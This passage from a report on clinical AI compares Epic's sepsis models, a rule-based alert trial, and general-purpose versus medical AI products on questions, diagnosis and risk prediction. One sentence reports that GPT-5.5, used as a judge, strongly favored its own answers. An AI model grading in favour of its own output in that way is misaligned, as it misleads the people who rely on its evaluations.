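The SCREEN trial, by Arabi and colleagues (2025), avoided that objection by counting deaths among all patients admitted to the wards, whether or not they had sepsis. It tested an alert that used no machine learning and fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: rapid breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

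According to Critical Care Reviews, the trial included 60,055 admissions at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which all wards start without the alert and switch it on in a random order. This lets a hospital introduce an alert everywhere and still have a randomised comparison. But patients with the alert tend to come from later months, so researchers have to adjust for anything else that changed over time.

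The covid-19 pandemic arrived partway through the study. About 12% of patients on wards with the alert had covid-19 at admission, compared with 5% on wards without it. The raw death rates were almost the same, 3.2% with the alert and 3.1% without. After adjusting for time and for differences between wards and patients, the researchers estimated that the alert reduced the risk of death by 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 23%. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, but the estimated benefit depends entirely on whether the adjustment was correct.

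The alert changed treatment, sometimes for the worse. Among patients who triggered it, 14% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, and 7% when they could not. Across all admissions, more patients in the alert group started dialysis or similar kidney treatment (4.5% versus 3.6%), and slightly more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. Both differences remained after adjustment. Most studies of sepsis models include only patients who had sepsis, so they would have missed harms like these in patients without it.

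This rule has no weights to refit, so a hospital can use it without training data. It may well be less accurate than version 2, and no trial here compares them. But the results suggest that studies of learned models should compare them with a simple rule as well as with no alert. If the rule saves as many lives, a small hospital would have little reason to localize a model.

### Who does the checking

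Epic counted 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, using version 2 in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, almost three years after version 2 came out. In TechTarget, Epic offered localization as its answer to differences between hospitals, but it cannot help the organisations on version 1 until they switch.

Epic leaves local testing to its customers. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients, and cite a 2025 study by Nong and colleagues of how US hospitals use and evaluate predictive models. The hospitals that publish validations are therefore probably not typical. Most of those in the studies of version 2 belong to universities or large networks and employ researchers whose jobs include this work.

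Mass General Brigham's experience shows what local tuning and testing involve. Besides training the model and running it silently for months, staff wrote database queries to identify sepsis under each definition and read 35 patients' records to confirm that the queries worked. They then had to decide which scores to count, and to analyse the results separately for different kinds of patients and hospitals.

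Another obstacle for small hospitals is that they have few cases. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small and mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 cases of sepsis among 11,215 encounters during the silent test. A rule of thumb is that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases, which would take one such hospital between 11 months and almost two years to collect. It would need about 20 years to collect 250,000 encounters for training. Fewer encounters might be enough, but the hospital would have to test that too.

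These two hospitals used the model that the whole network had trained, and its AUROC for their patients was 0.89, the same as for the network overall. Training on a group of hospitals can evidently work well for the smallest ones, at least when all the hospitals share a record system and a team of specialists. Independent hospitals could also pool their data, but they would first have to agree on definitions and make their records compatible.

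Even a well-staffed hospital may find it hard to test a new model before relying on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off for a study. The researchers could still have tested version 2 silently while version 1's alerts stayed on, but those alerts would have influenced doctors' decisions. The best time to test a model without this influence is before a hospital has any alert, but hundreds of US hospitals already have one.

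A hospital that can't manage a full validation can still run the model in silent mode for a few weeks and count how many alerts each possible threshold would produce on each ward. It can do this without knowing which patients had sepsis, and can then rule out any threshold that would produce more alerts than its nurses could handle. To estimate how many septic patients the remaining thresholds would miss, the hospital needs outcome data from its own patients or results from a place with very similar patients.

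## Whether general-purpose models do any better

The failures of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model are a reason to prefer general-purpose models only if those models would have done the same job better. Researchers have tested general-purpose models on three kinds of medical work: answering doctors' questions, diagnosing cases, and predicting a numerical risk from a patient's records. A sepsis alert predicts a risk, so high scores on exam questions or difficult diagnoses are only indirect evidence of how well a general-purpose model would predict sepsis.

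### Answering doctors' questions

The most disputed comparison appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Eric Oermann and colleagues, at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, tested three general-purpose models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 questions from each of two public benchmarks. MedQA imitates the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench measures how well answers agree with those of expert clinicians.

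| | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

The gap on HealthBench is large. On MedQA, Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, which could easily be chance.

The third test used 100 questions that physicians had asked a language model in their work. Twelve clinicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general-purpose models again did better than the two clinical products, which did about as well as the AI summary Google shows above its search results.

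Both companies objected to the study, as Spichak (2026) describes in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. OpenEvidence complained that the general-purpose models could have seen the benchmark answers in training. The study's peer reviewers had raised the same problem, so the researchers added the 100 real questions. The language models inside the clinical products may also have seen the answers, so it is unclear which side this would help. UpToDate objected that the sample was limited, that others could not reproduce the test, and that the test lacked a rigorous clinical standard. The researchers had published their grading rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set of questions.

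OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and their institutions required.

#### A second study with the opposite result

Later that month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence was better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a physician from the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing their source. Against GPT-5.5, physicians judged OpenEvidence's answer more accurate in 45% of comparisons and GPT-5.5's in 15%, and rated the two about equal in the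 rest. Across all three general-purpose models, the share of comparisons OpenEvidence won on accuracy exceeded the share it lost by 25 percentage points.

OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the 149 physicians who completed it, 1.2% of the 12,000 it had emailed. Among physicians who had no account with the company, OpenEvidence still led, but by less. GPT-5.5 may have done poorly partly because of length, since its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons and the physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Claude's and Gemini's answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's, so length does not explain its lead over them.

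In each study, the kind of system that supplied the questions performed best. According to Feng and colleagues, Oermann's team took its real questions from an institution's version of ChatGPT. Doctors may ask a chatbot and a medical reference tool different things, so each kind of system may have had an advantage on the questions it supplied, much as a prediction model does at the hospital that supplied its training data.

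That cannot be the whole explanation, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench and still disagreed. OpenEvidence scored far below the general-purpose models in Oermann's study and above them in Feng's. One difference is that Oermann's team had a panel of three AI models grade the benchmark answers, while Feng's team had physicians compare pairs of answers. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. But the AI judges still mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so AI grading alone may not be enough to reverse a result. OpenEvidence may also have improved between the two studies.

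The dispute over version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was easier to resolve because researchers could check each side's choices against the hospital's records. Here there is no recorded outcome, only graders' opinions of a piece of text, and the physicians in Feng's study typically spent about two minutes on each comparison. This supports Relins and Birks's claim that narrow models are easier to check, whichever kind of system gives better answers.

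#### A third test, and what the products are made of

Zhao, Yang and colleagues, who have no evident stake in the dispute, got a mixed result in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). They tested eight general-purpose models and two medical ones, OpenEvidence and the Chinese model Baichuan-M4, on Chinese-language questions. Physicians broke each expected answer into separate points and linked every medical claim to a source. A model's score was the share of points it earned, and any answer containing a dangerous error earned none.

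| | Recall of guidelines | Written cases | Real laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range across ten models | 0.975–0.997 | 0.292–0.658 | 0.182–0.447 |
| OpenEvidence's rank | near-tie | 7th | 1st |
| Baichuan-M4's rank | near-tie | 1st | 2nd |

The written cases state the clinical question, but with the laboratory reports the model has to work out what is wrong. The two medical systems came first and second overall, but OpenEvidence only narrowly beat the best general-purpose model, Kimi-K3, by 0.449 to 0.446. Zhao and colleagues draw no general conclusions about medical systems from these two, one of which they had to use through its website.

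Even a clear win for one side would have been weak evidence about narrow models, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are themselves built on large language models, which their makers do not name. Both products can answer questions on almost any disease, drug or test, so they are narrow only in the purpose they are sold for. The comparison is between general-purpose models sold to everyone and general-purpose models adapted for doctors. Feng and colleagues also interpret their result as evidence of what adaptation can add.

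Some doctors use both kinds. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education centre and was not involved in Oermann's study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on difficult cases. But Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who also commented on the study, said there was "insufficient evidence" that any of these systems improve patients' outcomes.

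### Diagnosing cases

General-purpose models have produced their most impressive medical results in diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, software that directs a language model through a case step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the software simulates a panel of clinical experts. It starts with limited information, decides what to ask about the patient's history and examination, orders tests, and revises its list of possible diagnoses as results arrive.

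EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22% when they could not. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper version solved 81% of the difficult cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

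These are large differences, but the comparison is with physicians, not with narrow models. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would send many difficult cases to a team of specialists. The cases were also simulations, in which software supplied findings on request. Real patients forget things, and some of their tests are delayed or inconclusive. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

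The 83% is also closer to a sensitivity than to a positive predictive value. The journal publishes cases that turned out to have an interesting diagnosis, so the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO would suspect a rare disease in someone with a minor illness.

General-purpose models would be hard to compare with narrow ones at open-ended diagnosis because no narrow model does it. A sepsis model can estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, but it can't start with an unexplained fever and work through hundreds of possible causes. Someone who trusts only narrow models would have to leave open-ended diagnosis to doctors. That may be reasonable, but the figures from *Science* suggest that it could lead to missed diagnoses.

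### Predicting a risk from records

Risk prediction allows the fairest comparison, because both kinds of model can estimate the same patient's risk and the hospital later learns the outcome. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) set up such a test at NYU Langone in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. They built five tasks from 668,331 hospital notes: predicting readmission within 30 days, death within 30 days, length of stay, a patient's other illnesses, and whether an insurer would refuse to pay.

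They first tried language models "zero-shot", meaning without training on examples of the task. On four of the five tasks, AUROCs ranged from 0.366 to 0.717, where 0.5 is chance. The models did better at predicting death. The researchers do not explain why in their summary. One possible reason is that notes often describe a dying patient's condition in terms any medical reader would understand, while an insurer's decision depends on rules that may not appear in the notes.

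The team then trained its own language models, called Lang1, on a mix of hospital records and internet text, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on past patients whose outcomes were known. The version with 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) had AUROCs 1.7% to 23.7% higher than zero-shot models up to 671 times its size. It also beat general-purpose models up to 70 times its size that the team had fine-tuned on the same tasks, by a smaller margin of 3.6% to 6.8%. The zero-shot models therefore did worse largely because they lacked local examples, which a hospital can supply. Including medical records in the initial training gave Lang1 a further advantage.

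This agrees with older work. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* reported in 2023 that small models trained on clinical text beat much larger general-purpose models that researchers had only prompted with instructions and examples. Those large models are now several generations old, and the tasks involved understanding notes rather than predicting outcomes.

Oermann is an author of both the Lang1 paper and the *Nature Medicine* study. His teams found that general-purpose models beat specialised products at answering questions but did worse than a specialised model at predicting what would happen to patients. These findings are compatible, because textbooks can help a model answer a question about sepsis but don't describe how one hospital in New York discharges its patients.

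Lang1's results don't clearly favor narrow models, however, because this language model learned partly from the internet, and fine-tuning it on several tasks together improved its results on others. It also transferred well to another health system, according to Jiang and colleagues. In the abstract of a talk on the work, Jiang (2025) adds that it held up better than other models on later data, but gives no figures. Jiang also stresses there that hospitals need calibrated predictions, but the comparisons the team highlights all use AUROC, which does not measure calibration.

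### Foundation models trained on health records

Other developers have built general-purpose models directly from coded medical records. The largest test comes from Epic. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models trained on the records of 118 million patients in Cosmos, a database to which 310 health systems contribute.

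Comet treats a patient's history as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result, a prescription or the passage of three months, and learns to predict the next event. It estimates a risk by generating many possible futures for the patient and counting how many include the outcome. If 12 of 60 simulated futures include a stroke, the predicted risk of stroke is 20%. The same 60 futures can also be used to estimate the risk of kidney disease or an emergency visit, without further training.

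For each outcome, the researchers also trained models, including logistic regressions and decision trees, to predict only that outcome, and compared Comet with the best of them. The table shows how the largest version of Comet performed.

| What the models predicted | Comet's AUROC against the best narrow model |
|---|---|
| Complications of type 2 diabetes | Higher on most tasks |
| Complications of high blood pressure | Higher on half of 10 tasks |
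| Complications of high cholesterol | Lower on every diagnosis |
| Attacks or sudden worsening of a chronic disease | Higher on 4 of 5 tasks |
| First diagnosis of a new disease within two years | Higher on 1 of 6 tasks |
| Readmission within 30 days | Higher (0.770 against 0.717) |

Comet performed about as well as the narrow models, with a slight edge overall, even though it was not trained for any particular task. The narrow models learned from the same multi-hospital database, so varied data alone cannot explain the cases where Comet did better. This is some of the best evidence that learning many tasks helps. The test was imperfect, though, because the researchers capped the number of examples each narrow model could learn from, and the same company built both Comet and the narrow models.

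Comet's weak results on new diseases may come partly from how it estimates risk, which is by counting how many of 60 simulated futures include the disease. The lowest risk it can predict above zero is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, but fewer than 1.5% of patients developed any of the six diseases. A patient whose true risk is 1% has a 55% chance (0.99^60) of getting a predicted risk of zero, the same as someone in no danger. Waxler and colleagues suspect that more simulations would help, and accuracy rose with the number of simulations in their tests. Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, Comet already did better than the narrow models on all six diseases.

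The researchers did check calibration, at least for predictions of how many office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions each patient would have in the next year. Predicted and observed frequencies agreed well. They did not check calibration within particular groups of patients.

The main weakness is the choice of test patients. Waxler and colleagues set aside a random 10% of patients for testing, so the test patients came from the same database and years as the training patients. This is internal validation, though on an enormous scale. The researchers leave tests on later years to future work.

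Stanford researchers Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah warn in *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (Stanford HAI, 2026) that this whole class of models simulates patients' futures, and that counting those simulations does not automatically give a real probability. They want developers to report calibration, to test models on very different groups of patients without retraining, and to check for shortcuts, such as relying on discharge codes instead of the patient's illness. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model seemed to use a similar shortcut by picking up doctors' suspicions from their orders. Comet often flagged patients weeks before a diagnosis, but its developers acknowledge that it may have been reacting to tests doctors had already started.

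Comet could not yet replace a sepsis alert, because its inputs leave out vital signs such as temperature and heart rate. Neither the Lang1 study nor the Comet study tested a general-purpose model against version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. A hospital could make this comparison by running both models silently on the same patients, with thresholds set to catch the same share of sepsis cases, and measuring each model's false alarms and calibration.

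### How dataset shift affects general-purpose models

Broad training may help a model handle unfamiliar wording or rare diseases when it moves to a new hospital, but the model still needs local information, such as how common sepsis is there. If the model's predicted risks are too high, the hospital can correct them with the same recalibration equation it would use for a logistic regression.

#### Prompts

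That correction would apply only to the instructions, or prompt, that the hospital used to estimate it. A logistic regression takes the same inputs in the same form every time, but the wording of the request is an extra input to a language model, and two hospitals, or two doctors on one ward, may word it differently.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier report on MAI-DxO, found that the system's step-by-step direction raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 percentage points without changing the models themselves. Results still depend strongly on which model the software directs, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026). Scores also rose with answer length when Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to the same cases, partly because a longer answer has more chances to include a point on the list.

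Feng and colleagues gave the general-purpose models in their study each question with little further instruction, as a busy doctor might, and they acknowledge that better prompts might have helped. Their result is therefore a fair guide to ordinary use, but not to the best these models can do.

#### Changes of version

The calibration of a general-purpose model can drift for the usual reasons, and also because the company that runs it on its own servers changes the model. A new version may be better on average but give different risk estimates for the same patients, so a hospital that chose a threshold for the old version would have to test the new one before relying on it.

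General-purpose models change much faster than Epic's sepsis model, whose two versions appeared four years apart. By the month the *Nature Medicine* study came out, Feng and colleagues were already testing successors to two of its three general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 (replacing GPT-5.2) and Claude Opus 4.8 (replacing Claude Opus 4.6). By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models than those tested in either study. OpenEvidence has no public version number, so Feng and colleagues could identify what they tested only by the date, 15 June 2026, and a doctor who uses it today cannot tell whether it is the same product.

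Prasad (2026), in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, concludes that the *Nature Medicine* study was obsolete when it appeared because its most recent tests dated from February. The study is still useful for judging which approach tends to work, since newer general-purpose models are unlikely to be worse at medical questions. But its age is a serious problem for a hospital that needs to know how often a particular product is wrong. The company may also replace the model several times before a randomised trial ends. A hospital can prevent unapproved changes by running a model with published weights on its own computers, though it then has to maintain the model itself.

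#### Test questions in the training data

A narrow model can overfit the records of one hospital, and a general-purpose model can have a similar problem with public tests, because its training data may include the questions and their answers. Its score then partly measures memorization, and may fall on new questions that are no harder.

Exam scores are now too high to be very informative. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the best of fourteen language models scored 94.7% on MedQA, compared with 87% for human experts, although it fell short of experts on another medical exam, MedMCQA. Zhao and colleagues found that all ten of their models answered at least 97% of guideline questions correctly. On the laboratory reports, the same models earned an average of about 77% of the points for identifying the relevant information, but only 16% for recommending what to do. Some of that drop comes from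 stricter marking and a different type of question, so it does not prove that the models had memorised the guidelines.

Private hospital records are a better test because models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The zero-shot language models at NYU did worst on this kind of data.
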